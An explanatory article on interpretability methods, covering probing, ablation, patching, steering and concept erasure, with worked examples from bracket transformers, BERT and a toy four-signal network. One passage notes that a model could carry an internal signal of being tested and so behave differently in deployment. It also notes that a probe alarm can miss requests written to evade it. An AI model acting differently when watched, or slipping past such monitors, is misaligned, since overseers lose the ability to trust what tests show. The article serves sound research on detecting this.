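# Telling apart a mechanism a model has from one it relies on

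## What is the difference between having a mechanism and relying on it?

A neural network can contain a structure, such as a concept that can be read from its activations or a group of components that can do a task, without its behaviour depending on that structure. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, therefore have to establish separately what a model has and what it relies on. Showing that a structure exists is usually easier than showing that the model relies on it, and people often mistakenly assume that the first also establishes the second.

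In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, for example, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where every bracket must close in the right order. The depth at any point in a string is the number of brackets still open, and the researchers could estimate it from the models' internal activity. On harder versions of the task, the estimate had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. When they deleted the part of the activity that carried the estimate, accuracy on those versions did not fall. But the models did need the link from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one.

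So depth could be read from the models, and they still closed their brackets correctly after it was deleted. Depth did play a part, though, when Sharma and colleagues also intervened at the point where the models compute which earlier bracket to link to. A deletion can also fail to remove all of the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the simplest case, in which a model stores a value y twice, as the pair (y, y), and the researcher deletes the first copy. The behaviour may well survive, but only because the second copy remains.

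### The parts of a model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Training fixes the model's weights; the numbers that a particular input then produces are its activations. The list that runs through the whole stack is the residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum. With the technical step of normalisation left out, the stream after layer ℓ is

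h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum over layers k = 1 to ℓ of [Attn(k) + MLP(k)]

where h(0) stands for the input tokens, Attn(k) for what the attention heads of layer k add, and MLP(k) for what that layer's other main block, a multi-layer perceptron, adds. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. The perceptrons work on each position separately and often supply remembered facts. Since everything is a sum, a researcher can subtract one component's contribution, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the model run on.

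A model rarely represents a concept with a single number. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers in an activation, and the activation lies further along it when the concept is present. Barez and colleagues consider this view of concepts as directions a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A model may have more directions than the list has numbers, in which case they overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for separating them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. These features are only candidates, and many may have no causal role.

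The word "feature" obscures this difference because researchers define it differently. Barez and colleagues include use in their definition, requiring a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as just a subspace of the activations and treat whether it means anything as a separate question. The phrase "a deception feature" in a paper could therefore have either meaning.

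Most of the evidence comes from four techniques. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property; if it succeeds, the property is decodable. An ablation removes a component or direction, or replaces its value with an uninformative one. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the output in a particular way. Probing only observes the model, while the other three are interventions, in which researchers change something and measure the effect on the output.

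A probe can decode a variable that the model doesn't use, and a model can use a variable that the probe can't decode. Sometimes a variable is both decodable and used. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting a direction that tracks whether a statement is true flipped a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes networks that kept using a variable after repeated erasures had removed every trace a linear probe could find. The networks ended up flipping the variable's sign depending on the value of a second variable. A later layer with access to the second variable could undo the flip, but a linear probe could not.

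### Reliance is relative to a behaviour, a set of inputs and a contrast

A mechanism is a structure inside a model that can carry out part of a computation. Whether a model has one is a fact about the network. Reliance is a relation, and the measure that Barez and colleagues use for the effect of an intervention shows what it relates:

effect of S on input x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced by r)

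Here S is the part under study, M is a score for the behaviour, and r is whatever the researcher puts in place of S's activations. Averaging the effect over a set of inputs gives the effect on the behaviour as a whole. A behaviour relies on a mechanism, on a stated set of inputs, if changing the mechanism in the intact model would change the behaviour, once backup mechanisms are accounted for. A claim of reliance is incomplete without M, the inputs and r, because the measured effect depends on all three.

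A model may rely on a mechanism for one behaviour but not for another. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 are told to think about a certain word, a readable trace of the word appears inside them and fades to baseline by the final layer, with effectively no effect on the output. The conclusion about the output is inferred from where the trace fades, and nobody in that comparison deleted the trace to see whether the output changed. Even if the conclusion holds for the text being written, the trace might matter to a different behaviour, such as answering a later question about what the word was.

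### A network with four signals

A network small enough to check by hand makes the rest easier to see. Its input is a cue x, which is 0 or 1. Signals A, B and C each copy x. Signal D is normally 0. The output is

min(1, A + B + D)

so the network outputs 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. A and B both feed the output, and either would do alone. C carries the cue, but nothing downstream takes it as an input. D is a dormant pathway: it could drive the output, and on ordinary inputs it never does.

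| Signal | Actual role | Probe for x | That signal alone set to 0 | A and B both set to 0 | That signal set to 1 when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Used, duplicated by B | Succeeds | No change | Output drops to 0 when x = 1 | Output rises to 1 |
| B | Used, duplicated by A | Succeeds | No change | Output drops to 0 when x = 1 | Output rises to 1 |
| C | Never read | Succeeds | No change | Not tested | No change |
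| D | Dormant | Fails | No change | Not tested | Output rises to 1 |

C gets the same probe result as A and B. Ablating one signal at a time makes all four look idle. In the last column, steering gives D the same result as A and B. The joint ablation gets A and B right but gives no information about C or D. Extending it to every possible pair would not help much, since C and D would both look idle even though D can control the output and C cannot. Setting A, B and C to 0 together also eliminates the output, so a careless reader would count C as a cause. The model relies on A and B as a pair, because they form the smallest set whose removal changes the output.

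Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traced the failure of single ablations to an old puzzle about causation. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If we remove one rock at a time, the bottle still breaks, so neither rock appears to be a cause. A related case is a backup that becomes active only when the main part is removed, which is called self-repair in neural networks. Mueller recommended injecting as well as ablating, and counting a part as a cause if removing it harms the behaviour or supplying it produces the behaviour. In the four-signal network, this rule identifies A and B but also D, so it is better for listing candidates than for settling what the network relies on.

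It is still partly unclear how often real models have this kind of simultaneous redundancy. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, and that contributions to an output usually add up instead of hitting a ceiling. Without the cap in the formula, ablating A would halve the output and reveal A's contribution. By 2026, however, Barez and colleagues cited multiple redundant pathways as a common reason why proposed mechanisms fail strict tests.

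Combining the probe with steering happens to sort the table correctly, since only A and B pass both tests. It would fail if the network also had a signal E that copies x and adds to the output only the amount by which it exceeds 1. On ordinary inputs E is never above 1, so it adds nothing. But a probe can recover the cue from E perfectly, and forcing E to 2 raises the output, so E passes both tests even though the network does not rely on it.

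The measured effect also depends on the contrast r. The table's ablations replace a signal with 0, but a common alternative is the signal's average, which is 0.5 if the cue is present half the time. Replacing A alone with 0.5 still changes nothing when x = 1, but when x = 0 it raises the output from 0 to 0.5, so ablating A now has an effect. Replacing both A and B with 0.5 makes the output 1 on every input, which damages the outputs for inputs without the cue instead of those with it, as replacing both with 0 did. Averaging effects over inputs can also mislead. Giving A and B the values they would have had on the opposite input flips every output, but if M is the output, the effects are +1 and −1 and their mean is zero. Barez and colleagues suggest also counting the share of inputs on which the size of the effect exceeds some threshold, which here would be all of them.

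### Why test prompts and deployment can give different answers

Suppose the test prompts for the four-signal network never contain the cue. Then x is always 0, setting A and B to 0 does nothing, and a tester could correctly report that the output does not rely on them on these prompts. Suppose instead that a phrase only real users type switches D on. D is then dormant on the test prompts, but on some inputs in deployment D alone produces the output, and removing it would change the behaviour. The network has the same weights and mechanisms in testing and deployment, but the inputs differ.

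A narrow test set can also make components look redundant. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both feeding a third that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may always fire together, so removing either one has no effect on the prediction. On more varied questions, one sometimes fires without the other, and removing either affects the prediction.

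Mechanisms that respond to the difference between testing and deployment are a particular problem for safety work. If a model has an internal signal that it is being tested, the signal will tend to be on during tests and off in deployment, so an experiment that uses only test prompts will mostly show how the model behaves with the signal on. Joshi and colleagues borrow the term transportability from causal inference for the question of when an effect measured in one setting carries over to another. They list several effects that did not carry over, including edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when someone rephrased the question and probes that failed on new kinds of data. Testing on more prompts helps only if the new prompts vary the feature that the mechanism responds to.

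### Three levels of causal question

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about model internals into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. Their worked example is a model's refusal to answer a harmful request.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refused each one, and checks whether the activations h at some layer predict the refusal y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A positive result shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal.

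An interventional question is about what happens when the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value h′, which Pearl writes as do(h := h′), and lets the model continue. If the refusal rate changes, intervening at this point affects refusal under the test conditions. The result does not show that this is the refusal mechanism, since other routes may produce the same behaviour, or that the effect would hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals).

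Counterfactual questions are about a single case. For example, after a jailbreak works, someone might ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. A correct answer applies to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires an account of how the model's parts interact.

In the four-signal network, the probe provides evidence of association, and the ablations and steering provide evidence from intervention. Interventions can also test reliance on a set of inputs, provided they include the joint ones that uncover backups. Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity, the claim that the output would have been different without a component. They place it at the counterfactual level and say that ordinary patching cannot establish it, because patching does not specify what else stays fixed.

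Two years earlier, Mueller, an author of both papers, had written that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks, where researchers control the whole computation. Both positions can be right, depending on how the question is worded. Suppose the four-signal network is run with x = 1. Rerunning it with A set to 0 shows whether the output would then have been 0. It would not, because of B. But rerunning is not enough to tell whether the output would have been 0 if the network had not registered the cue. Someone must first decide that "registering the cue" means A and B together, without C, and then the answer is yes. Questions about real models nearly always take this second form. For example, people want to know what a model would have done had it not recognised a request as harmful, and no rerun can answer that until someone has shown which activations make up the recognition.

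Published claims often go beyond their evidence in this way. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their methods justified. This was a pilot study that judged a claim's strength largely by its verb. Some authors may write "encodes" by habit when they mean only "decodable", and readers can't tell from the verb alone which they mean.

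## What does it show that a probe can read something inside a model?

To train a probe, researchers run the model on inputs for which they already know the property, such as sentences in which someone has marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and save the activations at one layer. They fit the probe to predict the property from those activations, then test it on inputs they had set aside. The model's own weights never change. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the simplest version, a linear probe, as

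p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the activation. The matrix A has one row for each possible label. Each row is a direction, and the further h lies along it, the higher that label scores. The vector b adds a constant to each score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Accuracy on the held-out inputs estimates how well the best rule of this form could predict the property from these activations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, express the same idea as usable information:

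I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

V is a family of probes, for example all the linear ones. H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average surprise, −log p(y), that any probe in the family can reach when given h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without h. How much information a probe can extract from h depends on the family. An encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the original, but no simple classifier could extract it. So a claim that something is decodable is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe.

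This formula does not include the layers after h. Deleting them would leave the model unable to produce any output but would not change the probe's accuracy. So a probe's accuracy cannot by itself show that a model relies on a property. It may not show much about the activations either, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the property.

### When the probe does the work

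If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from them. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this, which they called a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

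| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large perceptron does almost as well on random labels. Ranking layers by selectivity, the gap between those two accuracies, can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only reflect how easily a probe can identify words there.

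Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task nothing like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. One alternative, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to count the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, so that whatever the probe has to memorise adds to the count. Selectivity is still used, however. Barez and colleagues describe it in their 2026 survey and take a high value to mean that the activations really do encode the property. That is too generous, since random tags only expose a probe that memorises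 words, not one that relies on other cues.

### When the probe reads a correlated cue

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case, in which a probe predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy and a researcher concludes that the model encodes it. But many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may have identified the word and derived the category from that.

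A control has to match the cue that a probe is suspected of using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a given activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those probes therefore detect something besides position, but the control doesn't identify what it is.

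Another remedy is to compare the activations with a baseline B that contains only the cue, such as the identity of the word. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's seems natural, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common and 90% of the words in a text can only be one or the other. The remaining 10%, such as "love", are nouns half the time. Word identity alone then gives 95% accuracy. Now take activations that hold the category of the ambiguous words and nothing about the rest. A probe on these gets the ambiguous 10% right and guesses on the other 90%, for 55% in total. Subtraction gives −40 points, as if the activations knew less than nothing. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, gives the baseline to both probes:

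Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the probe receives both lists of numbers joined into one, with zeros replacing h in the second term. In the example, the activations add 100 − 95 = 5 points.

The correction matters in practice. With simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about part of speech and its second layer had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between layers was a loss of word identity. However, the method only removes cues that someone thought to include in B.

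### Ravichander and colleagues: a property the task did not need

Even when a probe correctly detects a property in the activations, the property's presence might be unrelated to the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by building a task in which a property could not help the model.

Ravichander and colleagues trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They started with a standard dataset of about 393,000 training pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help a model choose among the three answers. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on an equally large random sample of the full dataset, where tense did vary. Then they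 froze the models and trained probes to predict tense from the sentence representations, using new sentences in both tenses. No verb appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, so memorising verbs would not help.

For one typical architecture, the probe reached 82.93% on the model trained with varied tenses and 82.79% on the model trained with only the past tense, where chance was 50%. The same happened when the number of the subject or the object (singular or plural) was held constant.

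Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the model's input. The models had started with embeddings already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to 61% for the same architecture trained on the full dataset. Accuracy was still above chance and again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training (63.75% and 63.07%).

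One weakness in the design is that the rules for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time, so some other tenses probably slipped into the "past" dataset. A further experiment avoided this by using artificial strings of the letters a and b, where one string implied another if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect which strings contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller models held less of this useless information but were about as accurate on the task.

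All of these were small networks that predate large transformers. The problem probably persists in modern language models, because they have far more room for incidental information and their training text covers nearly every property anyone would want to probe for.

### Agarwal and colleagues: does readable grammar predict good grammar?

If probes for grammar found the structure that models rely on, models whose grammar is easier to read with a probe should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) looked for this relationship in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

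Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of probe to recover the syntax tree of a sentence, meaning the links from each word to the word it depends on, and scored each probe by the share of links it got right. They also tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They then checked whether the probe scores predicted the BLiMP scores across the models. None of the three probes predicted them to a statistically significant degree, and the best accounted for about 5% of the variation.

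When the researchers split the test into 13 grammatical phenomena, they found a significant link in only one, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. They were right to distrust it, because their control probe, trained on similarities in word meaning rather than grammar, significantly predicted the models' scores on irregular word forms.

The result also held for individual sentences. A model should need the link between "keys" and the verb to choose between "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is". But on three of four especially hard sets of sentence pairs, most models showed only 40–60% agreement between whether the probe found the crucial link and whether the model chose the right sentence.

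This is good evidence that a probe's score poorly predicts how well a model will perform, but weaker evidence about what the model relies on. Thirty-two models is a small sample, and most did well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation to explain. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so it remains possible that some depend heavily on the tree that the probe recovers, or on syntax stored in a form that none of the three probes fits.

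### Probing networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using a standard analysis, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same kind of check to neural networks. It compares probes on a trained model with probes on copies whose weights are random. If B random copies serve as the comparison, the p-value is

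p = (1 + number of random copies on which the probe does at least as well) / (B + 1)

One test compared BERT, a widely studied language model, with 100 copies that had random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the trained model was significantly better than the random copies only in the middle layers. The paper also repeated a well-known experiment that recovers the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did better, clearly so by the end of the network, but most of what the probe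 found was already in the embeddings.

A probe can decode the sentiment of a review from a random network because the review's words are still partly recoverable after passing through random layers. The original probes were therefore not wrong, but their success doesn't show that the model worked out the property. Comparing the trained model with random copies isolates what training added, which is closer to what people usually want to know, although a trained model could also rely on information that it merely passed along from the input.

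Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often judge their features by asking a language model to describe what activates each one, then testing whether the description picks out the right words in new text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In many settings the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. A description such as "this feature fires on the word 'bank'" can therefore be just as accurate for a network that was never trained. A measure of how many different words activate a feature did separate the two, because in later layers the trained models' features responded to a wider range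 of words, while the random models' features still responded to only one or a few.

### Influential but hard to read

Ravichander and colleagues suggested that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. That is reasonable if the probe would have found the property in any form the model could use, but often it would not.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. It makes its prediction from a summary token, which collects information from the patches. They took one image with shapes A and B and another with only A. In the middle layers, they copied the activation of A from the first image into the same place in the second. The prediction changed from one to two, although A looks identical in both images,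 so the activation for A must have carried information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes could recover the total count only poorly from such activations.

The pattern reversed in the final layers. Probes read the count from the shapes' activations with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations did not change the prediction. They resemble signal C in the four-signal network, which carries the cue but does not affect the output. Probes could also read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the prediction only in layers near the end, perhaps because later layers were still writing new information into it.

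The mismatch in the middle layers is less clear than it sounds because the probe and the patch faced different tests. The probe was scored on the exact count, from one to ten, whereas the patch only had to move the prediction from one to two. When Huang and Chang took a shape's activation from an image with three shapes and patched it into an image with that shape alone, the prediction rose from one to two and never to three. The model may have used a rough signal of "more than this" in the activations, and a probe for exact counts would score badly on such a signal. The experiment also covers only one model and 20 pairs of artificial images.

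Work on language models has produced a larger set of cases. A function vector is a direction that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed each function vector as the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without any, then added it to the activations on new prompts. To see whether the answer was already readable, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step to an activation from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of possible next tokens. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training, so it cannot learn the task itself.

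In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, steering worked but the logit lens almost never found the answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. On the capitals task in one version of Llama, steering gave the right answer 88% of the time, while the lens placed it in its top ten at most 5.6% of the time.

The logit lens finds an answer only if it is already in the form that the model's final step uses, so Nadaf also trained perceptron probes, with shuffled labels as a control. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, and no decoder found it in the other five. For the first letter of a word in one version of Gemma, the lens had 8% accuracy and the probe 91%, against 35% for the control. When the task was naming the colour of an object, the probes put the right colour in their top ten at least 82% of the time in every model. Probes trained on shuffled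 labels did too, because there are few common colours to choose from, so the high score is not evidence that the probes recovered the answer.

Even those five can't safely be called "used but unreadable", because steering was measured on runs with the vector added, while the decoders read runs without it. At the last layer the logit lens is the model's ordinary output, so its failure there means that the unsteered model was not about to write the answer. The vector may work as an instruction, such as "give the capital", that later layers carry out. If so, there was no answer to find beforehand, and the experiment shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it. For two of the Llama tasks, though, the lens stayed near zero at intermediate layers even after steering, so *Steerable but Not Decodable* warns that tools of this kind can miss such interventions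 while they are happening.

### When a readable signal is enough

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses what a probe reads. Shen and colleagues give the example of privacy. They could identify the speaker from a speech model's activations with 94.5% accuracy, and anyone who obtained those activations could do the same, whether or not the model uses the speaker's identity. Similarly, a probe that reliably fires when someone asks a model for help with a weapon is useful as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the signal.

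Such an alarm still depends on the signal and the danger occurring together on the inputs it meets in use, including inputs written to evade it. A probe that has learned the typical wording of dangerous requests will miss one that is worded unusually. And if the model doesn't rely on the signal, nothing in the model ensures that the signal will keep accompanying the danger. In the four-signal network, an alarm attached to C would be right on every ordinary input. But if further training removed C, the output would stay the same and the alarm would no longer go off.

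## Does the model use what a probe reads?

To find out whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, researchers can delete the property from the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes. This is concept erasure. In the simplest case the property lies along one direction w, scaled to length one, and the researcher replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (w · h)w

The product w · h measures how far h lies along w. Subtracting that much of w from h removes the part of h along w without changing the part perpendicular to it. The rest of the model then runs on the result, h′, instead of h.

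Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe trained on the edited activations can often find another direction that still predicts the property. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear probe, removes the directions it used, and repeats this with a fresh probe on what is left, until the newest probe does little better than always guessing the most common label. The researchers then measure the model's behaviour. If it gets worse, the model seems to have relied on the property, and if it stays the same, the model seems not to have. Either conclusion can be wrong, because the erasure may have destroyed other information or left the property in a form the model can still use.

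### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced erasure as a test of whether a model uses a property. They erased one linguistic property at a time from BERT's final-layer activations and measured how often BERT could still name the word at each position. Before any erasure, it named about 94% of the words correctly. Removing enough directions from any activation does damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They counted a property as used only if erasing it lowered accuracy more than the random removal did.

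| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical role) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
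| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the start and end of phrases far more often than chance, yet erasing that information improved BERT's performance very slightly. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing a property hurt performance, though six is too few to say much about the relationship in general.

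The top row is weaker evidence than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT and made it guess them from context, INLP removed everything for this property, and accuracy fell to 4.67%, the same as after random removal. They also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its last step. With the words visible, this fully restored accuracy for coarse part of speech but raised it to only 74% for dependency labels, so the erasure must have removed other information too.

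*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on three of the properties with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection takes the average activation of the words with a given label, subtracts the average of all the other words, and removes the resulting direction. It needs one direction per label, so at most 45 here, whereas INLP needed hundreds. LEACE removes equally few and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. The table gives the share of words that BERT still named correctly, with the result for random directions in brackets.

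| Method | Dependency label | Fine-grained part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than erasure for two of the three properties, so by the original study's rule the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used those two. With the other methods, all three properties passed that test. BERT seems to use fine-grained part of speech, but erasing it with these methods lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 in the original study, so most of the original drop came from INLP itself.

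Erasure can also fail by removing too little. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers, new probes trained on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points lower. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can apparently make the remaining traces readable again. So if behaviour survives an early erasure, the model may have recovered the property.

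### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. An edit is complete if it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity", the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels, is a different measure.)

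Both scores come from validation probes, which the researchers train separately from the probes that guide the edit. After a perfect erasure of a property with k possible values, a validation probe should give every value the same probability, 1/k. The scores are

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × d(output after the edit, equal probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − d(output for another property after the edit, output before it) / m

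Here d is the total variation distance, and m is the largest value it could take. For a property with two values, d is the difference in the probability of one of them. Suppose a researcher erases whether a noun is singular or plural, and the validation probe still gives "plural" a probability of 90%. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The main test used sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and were meant to leave the number of the nearer noun ("keys") alone. With every method, stronger edits were more complete but less selective. In an earlier version of the paper, Canby and colleagues reported that INLP, at its best setting in BERT's final layer, scored only 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep,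 which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite value instead of deleting the property, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

INLP's low score may be partly due to the scoring method. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were not trained on anything like an erased activation, and their output on one may not mean much. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a new method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than BERT. Even this score shows only that the edit fully changed what a validation probe detects, and the model may read the property in some other way.

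The trade-off matters because an incomplete edit can leave behaviour unchanged even when the model uses the property, while an unselective edit can change behaviour even when the model does not use it. Canby and colleagues found that more complete edits changed BERT's answers more, so a researcher who used only an incomplete edit would have underestimated how much BERT depends on the subject's number.

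### Three readable variables in the bracket transformers

The bracket-matching models of Sharma and colleagues show that the effect of an erasure can depend heavily on where it takes place. The models have two layers, each with one attention head. The researchers looked for three variables. Depth is the number of open brackets. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and it alone determines which closing bracket is correct. After `([{`, the stack top is `{`, so the only correct closing bracket is `}`.

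Probes can read depth, distance and the stack top. The depth probe reached a correlation of 0.67 and the distance probe 0.35, while another probe identified the stack top every time. The stack top is also visible in the second layer's attention. At a closing bracket, the head puts about 98% or more of its weight on the stack top, compared with about 1.3% if it spread the weight evenly.

Erasing depth did not lower accuracy on widely separated pairs. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed different numbers of directions and compared the results with those from removing random directions. The models' activations have 64 numbers, so the last row shows the result of deleting the whole activation.

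| Directions removed | Change in accuracy, distance erased | Change in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |
| 64 | −0.931 | −0.959 |

Erasing up to eight distance directions had almost no effect on accuracy. Erasing more lowered it, but erasing random directions always lowered it more, so by the rule from amnesic probing there is no evidence that the model uses distance at any of these sizes.

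For the stack top, the test was blocking the attention link described earlier, which lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Sharma and colleagues also changed an opening bracket to the wrong type and then restored the original activations at the closing bracket, one stage at a time. Restoring them before the second layer's attention recovered none of the correct answers, and restoring them afterwards recovered all of them. The full recovery was guaranteed, because everything after that point depends only on the restored activation. But the failure one step earlier shows that the model retrieves the bracket in the second layer's attention.

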